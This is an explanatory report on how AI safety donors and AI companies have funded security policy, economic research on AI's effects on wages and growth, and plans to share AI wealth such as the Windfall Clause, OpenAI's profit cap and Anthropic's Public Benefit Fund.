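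The Examiner raises a possible conflict of interest, because Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in early 2021 and Anthropic later urged Trump to keep the controls. American AI companies may well gain if Chinese competitors can't buy the best chips. But the donors chose to build a think tank around security in 2019, two years before Moskovitz invested. His stake could have influenced the grant of August 2021, although the records contain no evidence that it did. The controls also hurt part of the technology industry, because American chip makers lost sales in China.

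The Washington Examiner's statement that Trump "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports" can easily mislead. In May 2025 his administration withdrew a rule that Biden had issued that January to limit chip sales to most of the world, but it left the 2022 restrictions on China in place.

### What the money is meant to study

The funders' grant descriptions roughly indicate what they expected from this work. Sixteen of the grants to CSET, RAND, CNAS and the first policy fellowship have a stated purpose or go to a center whose name indicates one. Two of these are grants to CSET from the Hewlett Foundation, which is not mainly an AI safety donor. In the table, a grant counts as security if its description or the center's name refers to security, the military, China, biological threats or dangerous AI capabilities, and as public interest if its description mentions workers, inequality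 or public accountability.

| Subject named | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security only | 13 | $135.5M | 91% |
| Security and public interest | 1 | $0.3M | 0.2% |
| Neither | 2 | $13.5M | 9% |
| Public interest only | 0 | $0 | 0% |

Some of this result is to be expected, since these are mostly security institutions. If the $10 million for testing AI models were moved out of the security category, that category would still have 84% of the money. The two grants that name neither subject are the large ones to CNAS for AI policy in general.

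The only grant description that mentions work comes from the Hewlett Foundation, which is outside the AI safety field. The foundation's *Georgetown University*, which records a $275,000 grant to CSET from October 2024, includes the future of work in a list of security subjects. The foundation says its other grant was $3 million for CSET's research on AI and cybersecurity.

A one-sentence statement of purpose can't show how researchers spend their time, and titles can also mislead. Zwetsloot's team at CSET studied the "AI workforce", mainly to learn how the United States could get enough scientists and engineers to lead in AI. A search for "workforce" would count this as labor research, although the team treated workers as a national resource and didn't examine what happens to people who lose their jobs to AI.

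The fellows' known placements show a similar pattern. Lazzaro and Founders Pledge between them name placements at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State, Commerce, and Health and Human Services, but none at the Department of Labor. Both give only examples, so a few fellows may have worked there.

### Grants for cooperation with China

Some of the same money has paid for Americans and Chinese to talk. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* records $101,187 for a group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts. They were to study confidence-building measures, which are steps to keep states from misreading each other and starting a war by accident. For example, two navies might agree to mark ships that no human is steering.

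Open Philanthropy also paid Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, to write *Technology Roulette*, a report for the national security community on the risk of losing control of advanced technology. It then gave him more money to present the argument to American officials and security leaders abroad. The Packard Foundation made two grants totaling $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

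These sums are small. The two later CNAS grants for AI policy total about 133 times the funding for the working group with Russia and China, though some of that money may have supported cooperation. Meetings of experts cost less than a think tank, so the gap in spending exaggerates the gap in effort. Even so, a donor who considered a race between the two countries one of the main dangers could have paid for many more such groups.

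### Who counts, and what can pass

Critics say the security framing narrows whose interests matter. It covers citizens threatened by hackers and epidemics but leaves out a translator who loses her job to an American model, because her loss doesn't weaken the country against China. Critics also fear that the framing encourages a race. If officials believe China is about to take the lead, they will see any delay for safety testing as helping Beijing. Open Philanthropy raised much the same concern in 2019. Yet Buchanan told the Examiner that he had spent his whole career trying to keep America ahead of China in AI while also making the technology safe. He evidently sees no conflict between these goals, but they may conflict when a president has to choose between a faster launch and a longer test.

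Defenders answer that some of the worst dangers of AI are security matters. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon requires knowledge of weapons, some of it secret, that labor economists don't have. They also think binding rules are more likely to pass if framed as security measures, since members of both parties worry about China, while few Republicans will vote for stronger unions. The chip controls and Biden's reporting rule partly support them, because both made powerful companies act against their wishes.

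Neither rule needed a new vote in Congress. Presidents have wide powers over exports and national security, so they can issue a rule quickly on security grounds, and the next president can remove it just as quickly. California's SB 53 took longer, but it passed the legislature with support from labor and civil society groups, so it has more people to defend it.

The defenders' argument also explains why donors fund security experts, but it explains less well why they fund so few experts in other fields. Donors could have funded a dozen labor researchers at $105,000 each for $1.3 million a year, about 3% of the $42 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND, without ending any research on pathogens.

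## Economics research: forecasting growth or studying who gains

Suppose AI doubles a country's annual output from $100 billion to $200 billion, while the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, falls from 60% to 20%. Workers' total income falls by a third, from $60 billion to $40 billion, while owners' income rises from $40 billion to $160 billion. Nobody could predict the fall in workers' total pay from a forecast of output alone, even a correct one.

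Growth does help workers if it goes on long enough. With a labor share of 20%, output has to triple from its original level before total wages return to $60 billion. That takes about 37 years at 3% annual growth and a little over four years at 30%. A growth forecast is therefore part of the answer to who gains. If the critics are right about AI safety donors, the economists those donors pay will have forecast growth without studying how the gains are shared.

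### Growth models from the donors' circle

The best-known of these forecasts came from Open Philanthropy's own staff. Davidson (2021) asked in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* whether the world economy might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. The economy has grown by an average of about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20–30 years. At 30% it would double every two or three years, as he explains in a shorter version for general readers, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*.

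Open Philanthropy studied growth to learn how soon transformative AI might arrive, which would help it choose between causes. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by about 20–30% a year, and gave it roughly an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. Davidson was checking whether economics ruled this out, and for that purpose it made no difference who received the money.

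He argues that before about 1880, a larger economy could support more people, who had more ideas, which made the economy larger still, so growth sped up over the centuries. That loop broke when families in rich countries began having fewer children as they got richer, and growth in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year per person. AI could restart the loop if companies can build workers, because a larger economy will again mean more workers and more ideas.

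A textbook formula shows what this has to do with wages:

output = technology × capital^a × labor^(1−a)

In competitive markets, the exponent a is also capital's share of income. When a is 0.4, doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same multiplies output by 2^0.4, an increase of about 32%. When a is 0.8, output rises by 74%. A higher a means machines can do more without people, which speeds up growth and also reduces workers' share of income.

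Davidson describes this link himself. He writes that as capital replaces labor more easily, capital's share of output rises and growth gets faster. But he considers only what this means for output, and his main report does not forecast wages. In his most extreme example, Google announces robots that can do any human job for less money. He uses it to show how growth could take off, but it also implies that no employer would pay a person more than the robot costs.

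Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century at over 10%. This combines a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a more than one-in-three chance that it then causes such growth. The experts in a survey he cites expected income per person to grow by about 2.1% a year, and all of them thought it 90% likely that growth would stay below 5%. He also accepts that a few essential jobs AI can't do might hold back the rest of the economy.

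Epoch AI, which Coefficient Giving funds, later built a much more detailed model, *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025). It converts investment into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and from this calculates how many human tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available to do them. It then calculates the economy's output, part of which is reinvested in AI, and the cycle repeats. Anyone can use the online version to see how growth would change if a government capped the largest training runs or taxed hardware.

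*GATE* can't show what happens to wages, because it has no labor market to set them. It assumes a benevolent planner who decides every investment and a single household that represents everyone. In the country from the opening example, that household would lose $20 billion in wages and gain $120 billion from its shares, for a net gain of $100 billion. If one group of families had all the jobs and another owned all the shares, the model's result would be the same, but the first group would be a third poorer.

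The model also assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over either move smoothly into other tasks or leave the labor force for good. It leaves out long job searches and moves into worse jobs.

Erdil and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They modeled a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets will work, and they put a version with markets and wages first in their list of future work. Still, they explain their simple treatment of labor partly by the model's "relatively limited interest in labor markets". Leaving out wages was a choice, since other economists had already published AI models that include them. The paper names no funder, but Open Philanthropy had supported earlier work on explosive growth by two of its core contributors.

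### Models in which wages can fall

Four years before Davidson's report, Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate at Columbia, asked who gains from AI. Their *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017) starts from the premise that if an invention makes the whole economy richer, the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Few economists would dispute this. Whether the winners do so depends on politics and on how much it costs to transfer the money.

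Korinek and Stiglitz distinguish two ways an invention shifts income. First, the inventor can charge a high price for something nobody else is allowed to copy. Second, the invention changes the value of other people's work and property. For example, a translator's pay may fall even though she never dealt with the company that built the translation software, while the owner of land suitable for a data center gets richer without doing anything.

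One of their remedies, shortening patents, doesn't require a tax. Competitors would enter sooner and bring prices down, so cheaper goods would make up for some of the wages workers had lost. This is predistribution, and it would cost the owners of AI patents money. The Institute for New Economic Thinking, which George Soros helped found, supported the work.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models how wages change as AI takes over work, starting with the simplest tasks. Automation raises productivity, which increases demand for the tasks that only people can do, but it also leaves displaced workers competing for a smaller set of tasks. Wages tend to rise while investment in new capital keeps up with automation, and they can fall when it doesn't.

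In the long run, wages depend on how much complex work there is. If people can always find enough tasks too hard for AI, wages may rise forever. If human work has a maximum complexity, AI eventually reaches it and wages collapse, though they may start falling well before that if automation moves fast enough. The table extends the opening example through such a rise and fall, using invented numbers.

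| Stage | Output | Labor share | Total wages | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100B | 60% | $60B | $40B |
| AI does some tasks | $200B | 40% | $80B | $120B |
| AI does nearly all tasks | $400B | 10% | $40B | $360B |

At the middle stage, wages are up by a third, and a politician could cite the increase as proof that AI is good for workers. By the last stage, wages have halved. Someone with only a growth model would see output double twice and have no reason to treat the two periods differently.

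Korinek had ties to the donors' circle. He has led work on the economics of AI at GovAI, which Tallinn's fund supports. Davidson thanks him for reviewing drafts in depth, and *GATE* acknowledges his feedback. So the people forecasting growth knew an economist who worked on wages, and had consulted him about growth.

### Taxing capital when machines do the work

Philip Trammell, another economist who reviewed Davidson's drafts, wrote a survey with Korinek on growth under transformative AI. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, published it. In December 2025, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made one of the most radical arguments about distribution in an essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, whose title refers to Piketty's book.

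Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate when the return on capital exceeds the growth rate of the economy. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but may be right about the future. In the past, a country that built up a lot of capital had more machines than workers to run them. Employers then competed for workers, so wages rose and each additional machine earned less. If machines can do all the work, this check on the concentration of wealth disappears.

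Two hypothetical families have no wages and each earn 10% a year on their capital. One has $1 million and lives on the $100,000 it earns each year. The other has $10 million, spends $200,000 a year and reinvests the rest. After 25 years, the second family has about $89 million, while the first still has $1 million and cannot catch up by working harder.

Trammell and Patel conclude that only steeply progressive taxes on capital could prevent extreme inequality, and that countries would have to coordinate them because capital can move abroad. Economists have long questioned such taxes. Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd showed in the 1980s that, in certain models, the best long-run tax on capital is zero.

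Their result reflects how taxes on capital compound. A dollar invested at 10% grows to $10.83 in 25 years. If the government takes half of each year's return, it grows to only $3.39, so a 50% tax costs the saver 69% of the final sum. People may respond by saving less, which leaves the economy with fewer machines. Today this hurts workers too, because they earn more with better equipment, but that part of the objection is much weaker in a world where almost nobody lives on wages.

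A tax on spending wouldn't discourage saving in the same way. But the richer family spends only $200,000 a year, so even a high consumption tax would barely reduce its $89 million or the influence that comes with it. The better tax depends on whether the aim is to pay for everyone's living costs or to limit how much wealth a few families can accumulate.

Other replies reject the scenario itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubts that people would keep control of an economy in which AI did everything, or that their property rights would survive. People might also go on paying for human nurses, teachers and musicians, which would keep some wages high. Both objections are serious, but people close to the donors were still arguing publicly for a tax that would fall heavily on donors.

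### An economist outside the field

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, studied the same questions without AI safety money. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the US economy, and that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If AI lowers the cost of those tasks by around 15%, productivity rises by about 0.7% over the decade (0.046 × 0.15), whereas an economy growing 30% a year would grow by that much in about ten days.

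The gap is so large partly because Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI tools roughly like those available when he wrote, whereas Davidson asked what would follow if AI could replace nearly every worker. Acemoglu took his figures for cost savings from experiments with early tools, and AI systems have improved greatly since, so his estimate now looks low.

Acemoglu also studied who would gain. He expected AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from work, but to affect groups of workers more evenly than earlier automation had. He found no evidence that it would reduce inequality in pay.

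AI safety donors are not alone in their interest in growth. A leading critic of the industry's forecasts also started with productivity, though his paper covers who gains as well. Open Philanthropy could have asked Davidson for a chapter on wages, but it probably had no reason to while it was mainly interested in forecasting dates.

### Studies of workers and cash payments

Schmidt Sciences, which also funds some AI safety research, pays for studies of actual workplaces. Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Awards Over $3m to Study AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) lists 19 projects on productivity, pay, employment and careers, each receiving up to $200,000. The projects cover loan officers at East African banks, job seekers in Sierra Leone and American drivers who compete with autonomous taxis. Acemoglu sat on the review panel with other outside economists, including David Autor and Simon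 Johnson.

More than 300 people applied, so about 94% of them got nothing. Giving 300 applicants the maximum would have cost $60 million, about a sixth of what Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but a shortage of economists who want to study AI and jobs can't explain why the subject gets so little money.

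Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took up the question of lost income earlier than most AI safety donors. In 2015 he pledged $10 million to start the laboratory that became OpenResearch. According to the Observer, the laboratory ran a $60 million experiment with 3,000 lower-income people in Texas and Illinois, and Altman contributed $14 million of his own money. For three years, about a third of the participants received $1,000 a month and the rest received $50. These payments alone would total roughly $40 million.

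Recipients spent much of the money on essentials and had more freedom in decisions about work and housing, but the cash didn't solve problems such as chronic illness or unaffordable homes. The experiment is good evidence on what people do with extra income. It can't show how a country should respond to a falling labor share, because payments to about 1,000 people hardly affect wages, and because donors funded them, whereas a national program would need a tax that somebody would have to bear.

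### The new money of 2026

Two programs announced in 2026 are far larger than any earlier ones. The OpenAI Foundation committed its initial $250 million in May, and Anthropic announced a $200 million fund for economics research in June. Together they exceed the $351 million Coefficient committed in 2025, although neither announcement gives a timeline for spending the money.

One of the OpenAI Foundation's central questions is whether the value AI creates goes to workers as wages, to companies as profit, to consumers as lower prices, to governments as tax revenue or to owners of capital. The foundation also warns that a falling labor share could weaken workers' bargaining power and make GDP a worse measure of how well people live. Its program will pay for better labor statistics around the world, help for displaced workers and tests of new ways to share the gains.

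The foundation is particularly interested in simulations with many AI agents. In principle, these could supply what *GATE* lacks, because a simulation with thousands of different households can show that some lose while the average rises. A project that OpenAI already funds suggests how this might work. *NTU team's AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI* (Koh, 2026) describes a Singapore team that uses spending data from 1.5 million South Koreans to create anonymous profiles and predict how people would react to a policy such as a cash handout. A government could use such a tool to see which families a handout would help most, or only how much it would boost the economy.

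In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argues that if AI becomes a general substitute for labor, producing growth will no longer be the main economic problem, and governments should watch wages and labor's share of national income as well as unemployment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the challenge would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits", according to WBOC.

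Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund*, published in July 2026, details the fund's five priorities: AI in the workplace, help for people changing jobs, income support, workers' stakes in AI-driven growth, and public investment. One suggested experiment would compare AI systems designed jointly by companies and workers' organizations with systems imposed by managers. Another would give people a long-term income large enough to live on. The agenda also calls for research on who would really pay if governments taxed corporate profits, computing power or tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge.

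This is hard to describe as research on growth alone. An AI company that pays economists to study taxes on AI also contradicts what a simple version of Giridharadas's argument predicts. But studying a tax costs Anthropic far less than paying one, and the results may take years. The fund would be better evidence against him if Anthropic then supported a tax that its own research had found to work.

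### Who chooses the questions

Both funders set their own priorities, and neither announcement names an outside panel to select the projects. Schmidt Sciences committed far less money but gave outside economists a larger role. The OpenAI Foundation invited the public to describe how AI was affecting their work and communities. An advisory board that included the labor leader Dolores Huerta had earlier urged OpenAI to consult communities extensively about its grants, according to Fortune (2026). The foundation is free to ignore this advice. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*, the foundation also plans to run some programs itself, which will give it more control over them than a grant would.

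Anthropic says it will talk directly with workers and unions about its policy proposals, but the rules of its research fund favor large institutions. Most projects will get $5–30 million, and the minimum is $1 million. The fund's $200 million would pay for about 7 to 40 projects of that typical size. All 19 of Schmidt's studies together cost less than a typical project from the fund. An earlier Anthropic program made research awards of $10,000–$50,000, which suited doctoral students.

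Applicants to the new fund must be universities, research institutes or nonprofits that have run large field experiments. Anthropic explains that it found many small grants hard to manage and wants ambitious trials. That is reasonable, since a serious test of long-term income support is expensive. But a union that wants to test a theory about how chatbots change bargaining will normally need a university to apply on its behalf.

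According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation calls economic effects "part of the broader AI resilience agenda", which is a reason to count its $250 million as AI safety money. If that money is excluded, the older donors have funded little research on who gains from AI, apart from Coefficient's call for work on AI and poverty and grants to places such as GovAI.

Sam Manning, a researcher at GovAI, thinks donations will not be enough. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, citing The Washington Post, reports his view that companies can't contain the disruption on their own and that federal and state policy will be needed. Research can help legislators choose between wage insurance and a capital tax, but only if they trust the people who chose what to study.

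That trust is most likely to fail on questions of competition. If a few AI companies can charge high prices because customers have no alternative, part of the income that workers lose will become those companies' profits, and breaking up or regulating the companies might help more than retraining. Neither announcement lists competition law among the subjects to study. Anthropic welcomes proposals outside its list, so an economist could still apply, but she would be asking a leading AI company for at least $1 million to study whether its own prices are too high.

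## Windfall clauses, capped profits and other plans to share AI wealth

In 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT came out, AI safety donors helped pay for a detailed plan to give away AI profits. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk have each promised to share some of their companies' wealth, and Sam Altman has proposed a tax that large companies would pay in shares. People in and around the field have clearly thought about redistribution. Apart from Altman's, their plans differ a great deal from a tax, and they also differ from one another.

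### How the Windfall Clause works

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggested that AI companies sign a contract early, while extremely large profits were still unlikely, to give away part of any such profits. The researchers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, and their funders included Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI.

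The payment depends on the company's pre-tax profits for the year as a share of world output. In the report's sample schedule, the company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output. It owes 1% of the part of its profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

Suppose a company's profits equal 0.5% of world output. It pays nothing on the first 0.1% and 1% of the remaining 0.4%:

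0.4% × 0.01 = 0.004% of world output, or 0.8% of its profits

If its profits equal 2% of world output, it also pays 20% of the part above 1%:

(0.9% × 0.01) + (1% × 0.20) = 0.209% of world output, or about 10.5% of its profits

The table converts these shares into dollars, assuming for simplicity that the world produces $100 trillion a year.

| Profits as a share of world output | Profits | Payment | Payment as a share of profits |
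|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 billion | $0 | 0% |
| 0.5% | $500 billion | $4 billion | 0.8% |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $9 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2 trillion | $209 billion | 10.5% |
| 10% | $10 trillion | $1,809 billion | 18.1% |

An AI company could therefore earn $100 billion a year and owe nothing. At $500 billion it would owe $4 billion, compared with $105 billion in US federal corporate tax at the full rate of 21%. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything; Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output. The researchers found no company in history that would have reached the 20% bracket.

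They chose these thresholds because the Clause is meant for a future in which one company earns an unprecedented sum, and they expected other policies to deal with anything less. The 1% bracket is meant to get companies into the habit of paying, and the rate would not be unusual, since a typical large American company already gives about 1% of its profits to charity.

The plan also has a safety purpose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) addresses the concern that companies competing to build transformative AI will cut corners to finish first. A company that has to give away part of the profits has less to gain from winning, and so less reason to take risks. A donor who cares only about preventing catastrophe could support the Clause for this reason alone.

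### Whether a court would enforce it

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an American company could legally promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars, even though its directors have to act in its interest. They say courts judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. When the company signs, the huge payment is unlikely, so its expected cost is low, and the goodwill of staff, customers and governments could be worth as much.

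A shorter version of the proposal, also called *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), estimates the cost for a hypothetical company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. At that level of earnings, the company would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance, the whole commitment costs about $649 million today, roughly 60% more than the biggest corporate donor in the United States gave in 2015.

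"The Windfall Clause" compares a company's pledge to share extreme future profits to a grant of stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Nobody could have defended that much pay at a company valued at $100 million earlier that year, but the options were cheap when Facebook issued them.

Once a company has signed the Windfall Clause, courts would probably treat it as a binding contract, and American courts tend to enforce promises to charities anyway. Shareholders would have about three years after the signing to challenge it. The contract could count the profits of subsidiaries, so that a company couldn't avoid its obligation by moving income to them.

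But a company that owed money under the Clause would be among the most powerful organizations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that it might find a loophole, outspend its opponents in court or bribe officials. They suggest, among other things, giving the charities access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit, but they don't claim that this would be enough.

Signing the Windfall Clause is cheap only while a windfall is unlikely. A company with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a windfall gives up little, but as the chance rises, so does the expected cost, and shareholders have better reason to object. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in 2020 that time was running out. AI companies are worth far more now, and none of the plans OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced uses the Clause's formula.

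### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI, which helped fund the report, already had its own way of sharing a windfall. In 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the original nonprofit, that could take money from investors. OpenAI limited what investors and employees could earn, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, so if a $10 million stake produced $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

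Later investors negotiated their own caps, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", which would have left much more for the nonprofit. But The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would double in about four years.

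The cap ended in October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control and received a 26% stake, which Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued at about $130 billion. The foundation would get more shares if the company's value reached a certain level. Taylor had explained the change a month earlier in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, writing that the new structure would let the company raise the capital it needed and that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company.

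Whether the public gained from this exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old limits would have allowed investors and employees to receive $1 trillion in total. This figure is invented because the individual limits were private. The example also ignores the extra shares and any later dilution of the stake.

| Total value to share out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
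|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation's stake is better for it than the old profit cap if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse if OpenAI earns the kind of windfall the cap was designed for. The Foundation gained wealth it could use immediately, and investors gained the right to all returns above their old limits, apart from the Foundation's share.

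The timing strengthens the suspicion that investors wanted the cap removed before it cost them anything. If the first investors bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion, their stakes would, ignoring dilution, have been worth 100 times what they paid once the company reached about $300 billion. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, well above that level. Fortune (2025) reported the objection that the restructuring could send profits meant for charity to investors, founders and employees instead.

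The Foundation's control of the company should be worth something too, but mostly the same people sit on both boards. According to OpenAI's page on its structure, every Foundation director at the time of the change would also sit on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who would attend without a vote. Another Foundation director was due to leave the company's board within a year.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid

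Published figures for the Foundation's giving range from $7.6 million to $25 billion. Nearly all of them can be right, because they cover different years and mix money paid with money promised.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $7.6 million | Grants in 2024 |
| About $41 million | Grants in 2025, from the tax filing |
| Nearly $200 million | Money paid out by late September 2026 |
| $815 million | Commitments announced by late September 2026 |
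| At least $1 billion | Goal for the year from March 2026 |
| $25 billion | Pledge of October 2025 |

The 2024 figure comes from WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), which also reports that the $25 billion pledge has no time frame. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to fulfill it. The two figures for September 2026 are the ones Manifund cited. Almost all of the 2025 money was the $40.5 million for 208 community organizations. On October 1, 2026, the Foundation announced another $50 million for 163 nonprofits in *Supporting Communities*, probably too late for the September count.

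理财随手记 (2026), in *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？*, claims that the Foundation has approved $1 billion in grants and paid several hundred million dollars, a higher estimate that is hard to reconcile with the rest. Approved grants could exceed announced ones, but the article cites no source for the payments and is labeled as AI-generated, so nearly $200 million is the safer figure.

Even that is tiny next to the Foundation's wealth. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), reported that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The Foundation's grants that year came to about 0.025% of the total. A private foundation in the United States generally has to spend about 5% of its assets a year, which here would be over $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation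 is a public charity, so the rule doesn't apply.

There is a fair defense of the Foundation's slow giving. It got its stake only two months before the end of that year, had about $14 million on hand when 2025 began, and can't easily pay grants in shares of an unlisted company. Still, no rule requires it to give faster when the shares become easier to sell.

The grants to community organizations are unrestricted, and recipients can choose whether to use AI tools, including OpenAI's. The Foundation still picks the organizations, all of which are in the United States.

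### Altman's levy, free computing and the cash study

Altman's 2021 proposal would have gone much further than the cap. In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he argued that AI would move wealth from workers to owners of capital and land, so governments should tax both. Companies above a certain value would hand over 2.5% of their value every year in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash. An American Equity Fund would distribute the proceeds to every citizen over 18.

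A company worth $500 billion would give up $12.5 billion in shares in the first year. After ten years, its original owners would have 0.975^10, or about 78%, of the company. A couple whose house stood on land worth $200,000 would pay $5,000 a year. Altman estimated that within a decade the fund could pay each of 250 million adults about $13,500 a year, if companies and land roughly doubled in value. The couple would then receive $27,000 a year and, if their tax were still $5,000, come out $22,000 ahead.

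The proposal in Altman's essay would legally require a real transfer of ownership, which contradicts the idea that technology founders suggest only reforms that cost them nothing. But writing an essay didn't commit him to anything, and his later ideas have been less demanding.

In 2024 Sam Altman wondered on the podcast *All-In* whether "universal basic compute" might be better than a basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future model, which they could use, sell or donate. This might help someone with a good business idea more than cash would. But someone who needed to pay rent would have to sell the share, and its price would fall if computing became plentiful. Citizens wouldn't own the data centers, so the owners could still decide which model to run and on what terms.

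Altman had meanwhile helped fund the OpenResearch experiment, which gave people monthly cash payments. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of no more than three times the federal poverty line. OpenResearch randomly assigned them to receive either $1,000 or $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues reported the effects on work in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024).

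People with the larger payments worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower, but they received $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group, which left them about $9,900 better off. They spent more time on leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs.

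The experiment provides little evidence about an economy in which AI does most jobs, though both critics and supporters of basic income can cite its finding of a small drop in work. Participants could still find work, and they knew the money would stop after three years. The $1,000 supplemented their wages, whereas a basic income after mass automation would have to replace them. If few jobs were left, it would hardly matter whether the payments discouraged people from working.

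### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

On October 18, 2026, while preparing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. IBTimes UK's *Musk Said His Kids Wouldn't Automatically Get Company Shares* (2026) cites an estimate of about $48 billion for those shares. Divided among 340 million Americans, that sum would give each person a single payment of about $141.

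Anthropic wrote that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. It gave AI's effects on the labor market as an example and wrote that its existing $200 million for research might not be enough. So cash payments to people who lose their jobs to AI are possible, but Anthropic has not promised any.

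The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the fund can't use its shares for lobbying or political donations. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* adds that stockholders still have to approve the plan, and that Anthropic hasn't said who will run the fund, who can receive money or when. Because Anthropic will own the fund, the shares won't go to the public the way they would have under Altman's levy.

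Anthropic's board can, but does not have to, give the fund another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a starting point it has yet to disclose. How much the fund could own depends on how Anthropic counts these rises. If the company's value triples and each rise is measured from the starting value, that counts as four rises and the fund could own 13% of the shares. If each rise is measured from the previous step, it counts as only two and the fund could own 9%.

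Anthropic's founders have separately made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their wealth, though The Straits Times reports the figure as 80% of their equity. The difference is probably small while their wealth is mostly Anthropic stock, but it could grow if they sell shares and invest elsewhere. Anthropic also matches shares that employees pledge to donate, and about half of employees take part. The company says these promises and the fund together commit roughly 20% of its shares to the public good.

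That 20% is a very large gift if everyone follows through, but much of it may not be redistribution in the critics' sense. A founder can keep her pledge by giving her shares to an alignment laboratory or by paying for malaria nets, but neither gift gives an American office worker replaced by AI any claim on the income from that AI.

### Musk's shares for children

Musk answered Anthropic's announcement by recommending that it give the shares directly to the public. A day later he promised to give every child in the United States one of his shares in SpaceX, his rocket company, which also plans to put AI data centers in orbit. The Korea Times' *Musk says will give SpaceX share to 'every kid in America'* (2026) notes that he gave no details, and that the country has around 73 million children. At $146.03 a share, the gift would be worth up to $10.7 billion and use about 1.1% of the shares he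 controlled.

The plan became more specific in November. *One from the company and one from me personally* (Roy, 2026) reports that SpaceX would add a newly issued share to every active Trump Account, a tax-advantaged savings account for children, and that Musk would match it. SpaceX planned to transfer its shares in December and Musk his in June 2027, when he is allowed to sell or give away his stock. Musk had posted about "every child", but SpaceX's promise covers only accounts that are already active.

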